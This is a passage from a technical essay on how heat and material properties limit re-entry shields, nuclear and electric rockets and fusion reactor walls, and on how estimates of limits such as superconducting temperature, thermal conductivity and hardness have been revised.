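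A spacecraft entering an atmosphere has far too much energy for a coolant to absorb. At 11 kilometres per second, the speed of a return from the Moon, each kilogram of the craft carries 60 megajoules, about enough to vaporise a kilogram of solid carbon. A blunt shape pushes a shock wave ahead of the craft, which leaves most of the energy in the air. The air in front of the Apollo capsules reached about 11,000 K, while the surface of the heat shield stayed near 3,000 K.

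The Apollo shields were ablative, meaning they protected the capsule by wearing away. Resin in the shield broke down into gas, which absorbed heat and pushed the hot air outwards. This left a layer of carbon char that glowed and slowly eroded. In 1995 the Galileo probe used the same method to enter Jupiter's atmosphere at about 47 kilometres per second. The shield made up nearly half of the probe's 339 kilograms, and about 80 kilograms of it burned off. Vaporising that much carbon takes a little over 1% of the energy the probe arrived with, so nearly all the rest must have gone into the atmosphere.

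An ablative shield adds weight and usually lasts for one flight. A reusable shield has to get rid of the heat by glowing. A surface at temperature $T$ radiates

$$\frac{P}{A} = \varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

per unit of area, where $\varepsilon$ is its emissivity and $\sigma$ is $5.67\times10^{-8}$ in standard units. At 1,920 K, the limit for the Shuttle's wing edges, this is about 0.7 megawatts per square metre. A surface that could survive at 4,000 K would shed 19 times as much. A better material would therefore be very valuable here, provided it also resisted oxidation and kept the heat from soaking through to the structure behind it.

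### Nuclear rockets

A nuclear thermal rocket pumps hydrogen through a hot reactor and out of a nozzle. If the gas expands fully, its exhaust speed is

$$v_e = \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,\frac{RT}{M}}$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, $M$ the mass of a mole of the gas, and $\gamma$ about 1.4 for hydrogen. Light gases leave faster, which is why the nuclear rocket beats a chemical one even though its gas is cooler. The Department of Energy gives a specific impulse of 450 seconds for hydrogen burning in oxygen and a target of 900 for nuclear rockets. Specific impulse is exhaust speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, so these are 4.4 and 8.8 kilometres per second.

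The formula gives an exhaust speed of 8.5 kilometres per second at 2,500 K and 11.4 at 4,500 K, a gain of 34%. The reference case in *Project CERES* (Worden and Kennedy, 2026) is a one-way trip to the dwarf planet Ceres, for which the rocket must gain 10.95 kilometres per second. On that trip, the hotter engine would raise the share of the starting weight that isn't propellant from 28% to 38%. The same rise in temperature would improve a power station much less.

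Cooling the walls doesn't help a reactor with solid fuel. Heat flows from the fuel into the hydrogen, so the fuel has to be hotter than the hydrogen. The best American test reactor, Pewee, had fuel at 2,750 K and hydrogen at 2,550 K, according to the National Academies' *Space Nuclear Propulsion for Human Mars Exploration* (2021). That hydrogen temperature corresponds to a specific impulse of 875 seconds, which agrees with the formula. Pewee ran at full power for two 20-minute periods, and the niobium carbide coating on most of its fuel cracked badly.

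A nuclear thermal rocket for a crewed Mars mission would need to heat hydrogen to about 2,700 K. General Atomics reported in January 2025 that its fuel had survived six cycles to 2,600 K in flowing hydrogen, holding the peak for 20 minutes each time, and had withstood 3,000 K without hydrogen. The National Academies list older fuels that survived tests at up to 3,500 K, though not in a complete engine. Worden and Kennedy call the remaining work "a materials program, not a physics one". That seems right for a specific impulse of 900 seconds, but Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, puts the limit for this kind of engine at about 3,000 K and an exhaust speed of 10 kilometres per second.

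Engineers can heat the hydrogen further if they let the fuel melt. Houts, Thomas and Nassersharif, in *Centrifugal Nuclear Thermal Rocket Challenges and Potential*, describe cylinders that spin at up to 5,000 turns a minute and hold liquid uranium against their walls. Hydrogen first cools the structure, then bubbles inwards through the porous walls and the uranium, and would ideally leave at 5,000 K. They expect a specific impulse of up to 1,800 seconds, well above the 1,225 that the formula gives. The difference arises because very hot hydrogen splits into single atoms, which are lighter and release energy if they recombine in the nozzle.

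The walls still limit how hot the hydrogen can get. In the model, a wall at 1,500 K allowed hydrogen at only 3,500 K, because most of the fission heat appeared close to the wall. Three designs that did reach 5,000 K needed walls at 2,500 to 2,700 K. Raising the pressure from 5 to 20 megapascals added about 1,000 degrees, but the model left out the mixing of the liquid, which would cool its hottest part. The engine would probably also lose some uranium as vapour, so it would use more fuel and be harder to test.

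Another way is to release the heat directly in the gas. *Prospects of nuclear propulsion for space physics* (2010) describes Carlo Rubbia's proposal to coat a chamber with very thin layers of americium. Fragments of the splitting nuclei would fly out of the layers and heat the hydrogen far above 3,000 K, while the engine stayed near 2,000 K. The expected specific impulse is about 1,400 seconds. Making the fuel itself a gas does not fully avoid the heat limits of solids if that gas then has to pass through a solid generator. In *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion*, Shubov (2021) lowered the temperature of an earlier design from 4,000 to 3,500 K because 4,000 K is above tungsten's melting point.

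### Radiators in space

Electric thrusters avoid the limit on exhaust temperature by using electric and magnetic fields to accelerate the propellant. Those that Shubov lists reach exhaust speeds of 29 to 87 kilometres per second. But they need electricity, and a reactor that generates it also produces waste heat, which a spacecraft can shed only by radiating it.

US policy has moved in this direction. DRACO, the government's main nuclear thermal project, ended in April 2025 without a flight. Worden and Kennedy report that support then shifted to fission power and electric propulsion. NASA now hopes to send a reactor-powered craft, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, to Mars in 2028, according to KWBU's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026).

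The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A perfect radiator at 400 K sheds 1.45 kilowatts per square metre, and one at 800 K sheds 16 times as much. *Thermal Systems Engineering for Nuclear Electric Propulsion (NEP) High Temperature Radiators* (Grier, Stark and colleagues, 2025) examines a crewed Mars ship that would generate 2 megawatts of electricity and 4 megawatts of waste heat. If its radiators averaged 400 K, the ship would need about 3,000 square metres of them. In such ships, the radiators and their plumbing make up 40 to 60% of the propulsion system's weight, excluding propellant.

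A hotter radiator would be smaller, but it is also the cold side of the engine, so raising its temperature lowers the efficiency and leaves more heat to shed. An ideal engine that produces work $P$ releases waste heat $PT_c/(T_h-T_c)$. Dividing this by $\sigma T_c^4$ gives the area:

$$A = \frac{P}{\sigma\,T_c^3\,(T_h - T_c)}$$

The area is smallest when $T_c$ is three quarters of $T_h$. This minimum area is proportional to $1/T_h^4$, so the radiator's size ultimately depends on how hot the reactor and turbine can run. For 2 megawatts and a turbine inlet at 1,200 K, the ideal radiator would be at 900 K and cover only 160 square metres.

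Real engines do best with much cooler radiators. Grier and colleagues found that raising the radiator's temperature did not reduce the total weight, because a gas turbine has to compress its gas before heating it, and compressing warm gas takes much more work. The heat pipes that spread heat across the panels also limit the temperature. Those filled with water work only up to 550 K, and types that work at higher temperatures are still at an early stage. The team chose a turbine inlet temperature of 1,200 K because of doubts about turbine materials. By the ideal formula, raising it to 1,400 K would reduce the radiator's area by almost half.

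For now they see lighter panels as the best way to save weight. The International Space Station's radiators weigh about 7 kilograms per square metre, and the Mars ship's must weigh less than 4.5. Engineers have also proposed replacing the panels with a spray of hot liquid droplets that cool as they fly to a collector. This would save a great deal of weight, but the ship would lose any droplets that missed.

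### Magnetic fields in place of walls

A fusion reactor has to heat its fuel to over 100 million kelvin. At 150 million, a typical particle has an energy of about 13,000 electronvolts, thousands of times that of a chemical bond, so no solid could hold the fuel by touching it. The fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Because these carry charge, a magnetic field bends their paths into tight spirals around the field lines. In the 5.3-tesla field of ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, a hot deuterium nucleus would circle a field line at a distance of about 4 millimetres. The field lines run around a doughnut-shaped chamber, called a tokamak, without hitting the wall.

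The plasma is also about 250,000 times thinner than air. A cubic metre of it holds roughly enough heat to bring two litres of water to the boil, so touching the wall would cool the plasma long before it melted much of the wall. The harder problem is the heat that leaves the plasma continuously. When deuterium and tritium fuse, four fifths of the energy goes to neutrons, which have no charge and pass into the structure behind the wall. The rest stays in the plasma and eventually reaches the surface, along with the power used for heating. As *Isotope Production in Fusion Systems* (2025) explains, the average load on the wall is therefore about

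$$p_{wall} = \frac{P_{fusion}}{A}\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{Q}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the fusion power divided by the heating power and $A$ the area of the wall. The HL-4 tokamak that China unveiled in September 2026 aims for a $Q$ of 5, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *China unveils HL-4 fusion tokamak* (2026), so about 40% of its fusion power would end up as heat on the surface.

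For ITER, with 500 megawatts of fusion power and a $Q$ of 10, the average heat load on the wall is only about 0.2 megawatts per square metre. But escaping plasma follows the field lines to narrow strips on the divertor, the part of the wall that collects exhaust. *First divertor exposure experiments of a renewable boron pebble aggregate in DIII-D* (2026) gives loads of 40 megawatts per square metre in future power plants running steadily, and several hundred in short bursts. *Isotope Production in Fusion Systems* puts the limit for solid walls at about 10. Masoudi, Iraji and Rasouli (2025), in *Investigation of the effects of transient heat loads on plasma-facing materials*, give 20 as ITER's steady load, but ITER's designers intend the divertor to take that much only for seconds at a time.

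Tungsten becomes brittle well below its melting point, and this sets the limit of 10 megawatts per square metre. The divertor design in *Yinsen* (2026), a study of a reactor for ships, has at least 5 millimetres of tungsten between the plasma and the cooled copper. Hot tungsten has a conductivity of about 100 watts per metre per kelvin, so at 10 megawatts per square metre the temperature drops by 500 degrees across 5 millimetres. At 40 megawatts, it would drop by 2,000 degrees. The surface would still be solid, but far above the roughly 1,500 K at which tungsten's grains begin to regrow and leave it brittle. Hafnium carbide melts at a higher temperature than tungsten but conducts heat perhaps a quarter as well, so it would probably make a worse wall.

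The Shuttle's engine withstood 16 times this heat flow, with a much thinner wall and fast-flowing cold hydrogen behind it. But it had to last only hours, whereas a fusion wall should last for years while plasma erodes it and neutrons knock its atoms out of place. *Scientists Think We're Overestimating a Promising Fusion Reactor Ingredient* (Lee, 2026) reports simulations suggesting that tungsten is more vulnerable to this damage than researchers had thought. Steel for the structure behind the wall has similar problems. *A dual ion beam tests new steel under fusion energy-producing conditions* (DeLacey, 2025) describes a steel with billions of tiny titanium carbide particles meant to trap helium. The particles helped at first, but the steel needs more work before a reactor can use it.

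Most designers therefore try to reduce the load. They can inject a little neon, which radiates heat as light over the whole chamber before the plasma reaches the divertor, but too much neon cools the core. *Yinsen* still calls the divertor plates the hardest part of handling the reactor's heat. *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026), a design for a small experimental tokamak, combines strong radiation with short pulses. Its tungsten stays below 300 °C and has time to cool between shots, but a power station could not keep stopping to let it cool.

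A wall could also shed material, like an ablative heat shield, if something kept replacing what it lost. The boron experiment tested this idea with rods of small pebbles bound together. A machine would push the rods forward as their fronts crumbled. Earlier carbon versions handled 50 megawatts per square metre under a laser. In the DIII-D tokamak in California, researchers exposed a boron rod to plasma carrying up to 80 megawatts per square metre along the magnetic field lines. A power station would need to catch and recycle the pebbles, and keep the debris out of the plasma.

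Magnetic fields can replace a rocket's nozzle as well. Bailer-Jones describes a reactor with fuel in grains as small as dust, so that the charged fragments of splitting nuclei can escape. A magnetic field then directs them backwards. One design would reach an exhaust speed of 5,170 kilometres per second, about 600 times Pewee's. But its engine would weigh 110 tonnes and expel so little mass each second that the ship would accelerate very slowly. On an optimistic estimate, the ship would take about a thousand years to reach the nearest star.

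## How estimates of material limits have been revised

Designers need to know roughly where a limit lies to plan around it, but estimates of material limits have often been wrong. Drexler put the greatest possible strength three or four times too low. Experimenters have revised their estimates of tantalum carbide's melting point by hundreds of degrees, and engineers lowered their forecasts for nanotube cables once they allowed for defects. The reasons for such revisions are easier to see in four other cases: superheating, superconductivity, heat conduction, and hardness.

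### Superheated gold

A crystal heated fast enough can briefly stay solid above its melting point. In 1988, Hans Fecht and William Johnson argued that this superheating has an absolute limit, which they called the entropy catastrophe, typically at about three times the melting temperature in kelvin.

The liquid has more entropy than the crystal at the melting point, but the crystal's entropy normally rises faster with temperature and eventually equals the liquid's. Above that temperature, a crystal that melted without exchanging heat with its surroundings would lose entropy, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Fecht and Johnson concluded that every crystal must melt before reaching that temperature.

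The calculation is short for gold, which melts at 1,337 K and gains about 9.4 joules per mole per kelvin of entropy when it does. White, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Superheating gold beyond the predicted entropy catastrophe threshold*, give a heat capacity of 33.0 in the same units for the liquid and 24.9 + 0.0066$T$ for the solid. At $x$ times the melting temperature, the liquid's entropy therefore exceeds the solid's by

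$$\Delta S = 9.4 + 8.0\ln x - 8.8(x-1)$$

This reaches zero when $x$ is about 3.1, or roughly 4,100 K.

The last term comes almost entirely from thermal expansion, so White's team heated gold too fast for it to expand. They fired a laser pulse lasting 0.045 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at a foil 50 nanometres thick, then probed the foil with X-rays. Expansion starts at the surfaces and moves inwards at about the speed of sound, so it needs roughly 8 picoseconds to reach the middle of such a foil, and the gold melted after about 3 picoseconds.

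The team also used the X-rays to measure the gold's temperature. An atom moving towards or away from the beam slightly changes the energy of the X-rays it scatters. Atoms move faster in hotter gold, so they spread X-rays of a single energy over a wider band. The band widened from 45 thousandths of an electronvolt in cold gold, nearly all of it due to the instrument, to 122 thousandths in heated gold. Every laser shot destroyed the foil and yielded only about ten useful X-ray photons, so the team had to combine dozens of shots for each temperature.

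The gold reached 19,000 ± 4,000 K, about 14 times its melting temperature, or 11 times at the bottom of the error range. At that temperature, the X-rays still showed the pattern of a crystal, and the pattern did not shift, so the atoms had kept their normal spacing. The gold spent more than 2 picoseconds above the supposed limit, about ten times as long as one atomic vibration.

Without the expansion term, the entropies in the formula never cross. White and colleagues suggest that superheating may have no upper limit, though nobody knows the heat capacity of liquid gold well enough at such temperatures to be sure. The superheating does not violate the second law. Fecht and Johnson's calculation still holds for a crystal that is free to expand, but they mistakenly applied it to constrained crystals too.

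This nearly fivefold change in the limit doesn't help furnaces or engines, because their parts have to last longer than three trillionths of a second. Gold that hot at its normal density pushes outwards with a pressure of very roughly 100 GPa, and only the inertia of its atoms holds it together.

### The old ceiling on superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below its critical temperature, $T_c$. In the standard theory, which dates from 1957, vibrations of the crystal draw electrons into pairs that move without losing energy. Superconductors that work this way are called conventional. A single quantum of vibration is called a phonon.

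Two quantities largely determine $T_c$ in these materials. One is the average phonon frequency $\omega$, which physicists often express as a temperature, and the other is $\lambda$, the strength of the coupling between electrons and phonons. Leaving out the repulsion between electrons, the formula that William McMillan published in 1968 becomes, in its modern form,

$$T_c \approx \frac{\omega}{1.2}\,\exp\left(-1.04\,\frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda}\right)$$

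Stronger coupling $\lambda$ seems to raise $T_c$, but it also softens the crystal and lowers its vibration frequency $\omega$. Within a family of similar materials, $\omega$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so $T_c$ peaks when $\lambda$ is about 2. Using values from real materials, McMillan estimated a maximum of 30 to 40 K, according to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*. Typical values for the best family then known give about 25 K, as *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) explains.

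Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson proposed an even lower limit. One of their arguments assumed that a stable material must have a positive static dielectric function, a measure of how it responds to a fixed electric charge. That assumption led to a maximum of about 10 K, according to *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*.

Other physicists objected at once. Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, recounts that Cohen eventually accepted the criticism but Anderson never did, and that in 1986 most physicists still believed phonons could not raise $T_c$ above 30 or 40 K. The record was then 23 K, so a slightly higher limit seemed natural. According to *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), many physicists at one time even thought a complete theory should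 predict a limit of around 30 K. That is a poor test of a theory, because it favors agreement with whatever experimenters have found so far.

In addition, McMillan's formula works only up to a $\lambda$ of about 1.5, so the peak at 2 lies outside its range. The full equations have no peak, and some superconductors have a $\lambda$ well above 2.

### What experimenters found

The table lists the main records, mostly from Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*.

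| Year | Material | $T_c$ (K) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 | Ordinary |
| 1974 | Niobium-germanium film | 23 | Ordinary |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury barium calcium copper oxide | 133 | Ordinary |
| 1994 | The same copper oxide | 164 | 31 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 | 180–190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum scandium hydride | 298 | 260 GPa |
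| 2026 | The 1993 copper oxide, after squeezing | 151 | Ordinary |

The copper oxide superconductors, discovered in 1986, exceeded the ceiling without disproving the argument for it, because their electrons probably pair through some mechanism other than phonons. Another family, the nickel oxides, reached 100.5 K under pressure in August 2026, according to Zhu Hanbin's *Nickel oxide superconductors pass 100 K* (2026), a news report in Chinese.

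Hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen, are conventional superconductors and direct counterexamples to Cohen and Anderson's argument. Sadovskii calls them its final, experimental rebuttal. Hydrogen atoms are so light that they vibrate very fast, and under very high pressure those vibrations couple strongly to the electrons.

The 2025 hydride record is above room temperature. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) squeezed a lanthanum-scandium alloy and a source of hydrogen between two diamonds and heated them with a laser, to make a compound that their calculations had predicted. The resistance dropped sharply between 283 and 298 K in four samples, and in two of them it fell to zero within the measurement noise. A magnetic field of 9 teslas lowered $T_c$ by 11 K in one sample, as expected for a superconductor.

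The samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for the team to check whether they expelled magnetic fields, the other standard sign of superconductivity. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room temperature superconductivity at high pressures* quotes a researcher who was not sure that the predicted compound was the one superconducting. Caution is reasonable in this field because an earlier claim of superconductivity at 15 °C was retracted in 2022, according to an editor's note on Science News' *The first room-temperature superconductor has finally been found*. The new evidence is considerably better than a single resistance curve, but a magnetic test would make it much stronger.

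A superconductor that works only between diamond anvils has little practical use, so Deng and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of pressure after removing it. They squeezed crystals of the mercury copper oxide to between 10 and 30 GPa, cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. The crystals kept a $T_c$ of 147 to 151 K, up to 18 K above normal, probably because strain or defects preserved part of the change caused by the pressure.

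The improvement fades as the crystal warms. One sample's $T_c$ fell from 147 to 143 K after a cycle up to room temperature, then to about 140 K after the team took it out of the press. Another kept its raised $T_c$ for at least three days at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A third briefly behaved like a superconductor at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce this.

The copper oxides also count against Drexler's guess that the best conductors of electricity would be simple, although the strongest materials are simple. The best superconductor at ordinary pressure combines five elements, with sixteen atoms in its chemical formula plus a little extra oxygen, and no theory led chemists to it.

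### New ceilings for superconductors

*Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* replaces the properties of known materials with constants of nature. The fastest vibrations should occur in a solid of the lightest atoms, hydrogen, with bonds of about the Rydberg energy. Their frequency, as a temperature, is

$$\omega_{max} = \frac{E_R}{k}\sqrt{\frac{m_e}{m_p}} \approx 3{,}680\ \text{K}$$

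compared with about 2,240 K for diamond. Since $T_c$ is at most about 0.1 to 0.2 times the phonon frequency in models of stable crystals, this gives a limit of 370 to 740 K. The paper presents it as an order of magnitude, 100 to 1,000 K.

Sadovskii's formulas support that range even if coupling can grow without limit. For very strong coupling, $T_c$ is $0.182\sqrt{\lambda}$ times the actual phonon frequency. In his simplest model, coupling lowers that frequency from its original value $\Omega_0$ to $\Omega_0/\sqrt{1+2\lambda}$. Together these give

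$$T_c = 0.182\,\Omega_0\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}}$$

which levels off at $0.13\,\Omega_0$, or about 470 K if $\Omega_0$ is 3,680 K.

A real material probably cannot get close to this. *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) analysed calculations for more than 20,000 metals. A few hydrides had vibrations as fast as 5,400 K, but these were inside hydrogen molecules and barely affected the electrons. The average frequency that matters for $T_c$ rarely exceeded 1,800 K. That frequency and a $\lambda$ of 2 would together give a $T_c$ of 260 K, but no compound came near having both. Compounds with high average frequencies mostly had weak coupling.

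The best compounds they found, two hydrides of lithium with silver or gold, should superconduct at about 109 and 116 K by one method of calculation and 83 and 91 K by another. Neither is chemically stable, and compounds in their data with a higher predicted $T_c$ tended to be less stable. They conclude that conventional superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure is extremely unlikely.

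Like McMillan's, this ceiling depends on which materials people have examined, but 20,000 compounds are a far better sample than he had. It also applies only to conventional superconductors. The mercury copper oxide already exceeds it, and nobody has done a comparable survey of materials of that kind.

The old ceiling has lasted surprisingly well for conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure. Magnesium diboride has the highest $T_c$ among them, at 39 K. Every material that has clearly exceeded 40 K has done so under high pressure, through a different mechanism, or both.

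### Boron arsenide

Estimates of how well boron arsenide conducts heat have gone up, down and up again in twelve years. In an electrical insulator or semiconductor, most of the heat is carried by phonons, which are quantized vibrations of the crystal, and they carry it further when they collide less. The usual collision involves three phonons, with two merging into one or one splitting into two, and it must conserve energy. Boron atoms are much lighter than arsenic atoms, so boron arsenide has a wide gap between its low-frequency and high-frequency vibrations. Two low-frequency phonons often have too little combined energy to form a high-frequency one, which rules out many three-phonon collisions.

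In 2013 David Broido and others predicted from this that the crystal would have a thermal conductivity of around 2,200 watts per metre per kelvin, rivalling diamond, the best ordinary conductor of heat. By 2017 theorists had added collisions of four phonons, normally rare enough to ignore, to the calculation. Because the crystal has so few three-phonon collisions, the four-phonon ones mattered a great deal, and the prediction fell to about 1,400. Schafler, in *UH Researchers Help Break Thermal Conductivity Barrier with Boron Arsenide Discovery*, gives the revised ceiling as 1,360 and reports that most researchers then stopped expecting anything higher.

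Measurements of about 1,300 seemed to confirm the lower figure. Zhifeng Ren's group at the University of Houston thought the agreement was too good, because the theory described a perfect crystal and the samples had many defects. The resistances to heat flow that come from different causes roughly add together, so if a perfect crystal had a conductivity of 1,360, all the defects in a sample measured at 1,300 would account for only 4% of its resistance.

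Niyikiza, Xiang and colleagues (2025) purified their arsenic and grew boron arsenide crystals with much less silicon, carbon and oxygen. In *Thermal conductivity of boron arsenide above 2100 watts per meter per Kelvin*, they report measuring a thermal conductivity of more than 2,100 watts per meter per kelvin at room temperature. If that is right, defects caused at least 38% of the thermal resistance in the older samples.

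Theorists cannot yet explain the result. The conductivity fell with temperature as $T^{-1.8}$, which suggests that four-phonon collisions matter even more than the theory allowed. To also fit the high value, the researchers had to reduce the rate of three-phonon collisions over part of the frequency range, without a physical reason. *Slow Thermalization and Long-Lived Coherence across Acoustic Phonon Branches in BAs* (2026) still says that four-phonon collisions help reconcile theory and measurement. An independent measurement on equally pure crystals would help resolve the question.

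Boron arsenide is about as simple as a compound can be, with only two elements and a structure like diamond's, yet calculations of its limit were wrong by about half. Drexler was probably right that simple materials are easier to search through, but their properties are not necessarily easy to calculate.

### Hexagonal diamond

The carbon atoms in diamond form puckered layers that can stack in two ways. The pattern repeats every three layers in ordinary diamond and every two in hexagonal diamond. The bonds are almost the same, but in 2009 Pan, Sun and colleagues calculated that hexagonal diamond would be 58% harder than ordinary diamond, because the pressure under an indenter should flip some of its bonds into a stronger arrangement.

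Engineers measure hardness by pressing a diamond pyramid into a surface and dividing the force by the area of the dent. Ordinary diamond has a hardness of roughly 100 to 110 GPa. For a long time nobody could test hexagonal diamond this way, because in nature it occurs only as tiny grains inside meteorites. Some researchers doubted that it could exist as a separate material. In 2025 a group at Jilin University in China made it by heating compressed graphite and reported a hardness of 155 GPa, which is close to the predicted advantage over ordinary diamond.

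A group led from Zhengzhou University made larger, pure pieces of hexagonal diamond in March 2026. They compressed well-ordered graphite at 20 GPa and 1,300 °C so that its layers slid into the hexagonal stacking. According to *Hexagonal Diamond Has Been Developed by Chinese Researchers*, an announcement from China's national science foundation (NSFC), the material was harder than ordinary diamond, stiffer against shear and more stable when hot.

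Hexagonal diamond now seems well established as harder than ordinary diamond, but how much harder is less certain. The pyramid of ordinary diamond used to measure hardness deforms when it presses on something harder, and light loads tend to give higher readings than heavy ones. Brazhkin and Solozhenko allowed for a gain of 10 to 20% over diamond in resistance to squeezing, and a hardness advantage of about that size would be easier to explain than one of 58%. A small gain in hardness also need not bring the same gain in tensile strength.

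### Which kinds of limit failed

| Property | Old limit | Kind | Why it failed | Newer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superheating of gold | 3 times the melting temperature | Model-based ceiling | The crystal had no time to expand | 14 times |
| Critical temperature | 30–40 K | Model-based ceiling | New mechanism, or hydrogen under pressure | 151 K, or 298 K at 260 GPa |
| Heat conduction in boron arsenide | 1,360 W/m·K | Model-based ceiling | Wrong rates of phonon collisions | Above 2,100 |
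| Hardness | Ordinary diamond | Record | Nobody had made pure hexagonal diamond | Up to 155 GPa reported |

Three of the four were ceilings based on models, and the fourth was only a record, which should be expected to be broken. No fundamental bound failed, but this is weaker evidence for such bounds than it seems, because most of them are so far above what any real material achieves that experimenters have had little chance to break them.

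All four limits were revised upward, partly because one good specimen is enough to show that an estimate is too low. Lowering an estimate takes a better theory, as it did for boron arsenide in 2017, because no number of bad specimens can show that it is too high. Limits that turn out to be wrong also attract more attention than those that hold. Carnot's limit on heat engines has stood for two centuries, and Drexler's 4,000 °C limit has stood for forty years with only small corrections. The four revised limits therefore don't show how often such estimates are wrong.

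The largest revisions came when experimenters changed the conditions, by heating for only a few picoseconds or applying enormous pressure, or when a second mechanism was discovered. Where the conditions and the mechanism stayed the same, the values rose by about half or less. The only known mechanism for strength at ordinary pressure is the chemical bond. A large revision would require a second mechanism, like the one found in copper oxide superconductors, and nobody has seen a sign of one.

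### Michelson's mistake

Drexler expected readers to distrust any claim about permanent limits, because physicists had wrongly thought their subject nearly complete before. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had already found the most important laws, and that future discoveries would lie in "the sixth place of decimals". Within three years others had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and relativity and quantum mechanics followed.

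Drexler gave two main replies. First, physics in 1894 had an obvious gap, because no scientist could properly explain why a desk was solid and brown while air was transparent. In a world made of matter, he wrote, that gap was in the first decimal place. Second, Michelson was largely right about the laws he had in mind. Under the conditions that engineers usually meet, relativity and quantum theory have changed Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism only in distant decimal places. Drexler expected further revolutions at the extremes of energy and gravity, far from the conditions in which machines operate.

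A nanotube ring spinning at its bursting speed of 7.3 kilometres per second is among the fastest machines that atoms would allow, yet relativity changes the momentum of its rim by only about three parts in ten billion. Relativity matters mainly inside heavy atoms such as gold, whose innermost electrons move at more than half the speed of light. It is the reason gold is yellow, but physicists have known how to include these effects in their calculations since about 1930.

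Particle physics since 1986 also supports him. Experimenters have found the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson, none of which could serve as a machine part. Dark matter is a possible exception, since astronomers have good evidence for it and it may consist of an unknown stable particle. But such a particle would pass through ordinary matter, so it would be very hard to build with.

His first reply is less reassuring if someone repeats the desk test today. Physicists still don't agree on why the mercury copper oxide superconducts at 133 K, forty years after the discovery of the first copper oxide superconductors. They cannot work out what the known laws imply for so many electrons at once, though nobody doubts that those laws govern them.

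None of the four revisions needed a new law of physics. The estimates that failed were wrong because someone had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct laws. Drexler's answer to Michelson is therefore a good argument that limits exist and won't move, but it gives little support to any particular number. Drexler himself wrote that knowing the fundamental laws does not tell engineers exactly where the limits lie. For strength, at least, the measured values for graphene and single nanotubes agree with the calculations.

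### Allowing for a flawed argument

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, proposed a way to take such mistakes into account. They were writing about disasters that experts consider almost impossible, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. When an argument gives a chance of one in a billion, they pointed out, the argument itself is far more likely than that to contain an error. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

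$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the event happens anyway, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the event happens. An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculation. Drexler's reply to Michelson deals only with the theory.

Take the claim that no solid at ordinary pressure can have more than twice graphene's measured strength, or 260 GPa. Let $X$ be the discovery of one that does, in a piece thick enough to have a clear cross-section. The argument against it is that carbon packs in more strong bonds than any other element and that calculations of bond strength agree with experiment. Suppose that, if this argument is sound, the chance of $X$ is only 0.1%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that in that case the chance of $X$ is 10%.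 These numbers are only illustrative, but they give

$$P(X) = 0.001\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%, eleven times what the argument alone would suggest. More than nine tenths of this comes from the second term. Better calculations that cut the 0.1% to 0.01% would barely help, because the total would still be about 1.0%.

Lowering the chance that the argument is flawed is more useful. If a direct test or a second line of reasoning cut that chance from 10% to 2%, the total probability of $X$ would fall to about 0.3%. The 10% is hard to justify precisely. Someone impressed by the history of superconductors might choose 30% instead, and 20% for the chance of $X$ if the argument is flawed, which would raise the total to about 6%.

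There are more arguments against a claim of much greater strength. A solid a hundred times as strong as graphene would also exceed the estimate of 1,500 to 6,000 GPa based on the Rydberg energy and the Bohr radius. If that estimate had a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and its errors were independent of those in the argument about carbon, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.5%, and even if both were wrong, such a solid might not exist.

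But the two arguments aren't fully independent, because both depend on the assumptions that ordinary electrons hold the atoms together and that a flawless crystal fails at a stress of roughly a tenth of its stiffness. An error in either assumption could undermine both arguments, so multiplying their separate chances of being wrong makes the limit look more certain than it is.

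## Searching for the best possible material

The argument that no solid can be much stronger than graphene would fail if a compound nobody has made yet turned out to be much stronger. Chemists have made only a tiny share of the possible compounds. The rest probably include some improvements, but any gains in strength and heat resistance are likely to be small.

### How many materials there are

There are 4,950 ways to choose two elements from the 100 that chemists know best, 161,700 ways to choose three, and 3,921,225 ways to choose four. In *Coevolutionary search for optimal materials in the space of all possible compounds*, Allahyari and Oganov (2018) estimated that experimenters had studied about 72% of the pairs, 16% of the triples and 0.6% of the quadruples.

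Each combination of elements allows many formulas. *Descriptors for Machine Learning of Materials Data* (2017) counts the formulas drawn from 82 non-radioactive elements, with at most 15 atoms of each. There are 88,560 ways to choose three elements and 2,881 ratios in which to combine them, which makes about 255 million formulas. The same rule gives about 83 billion formulas with four elements. The main database of known inorganic crystals held only about 100,000 entries.

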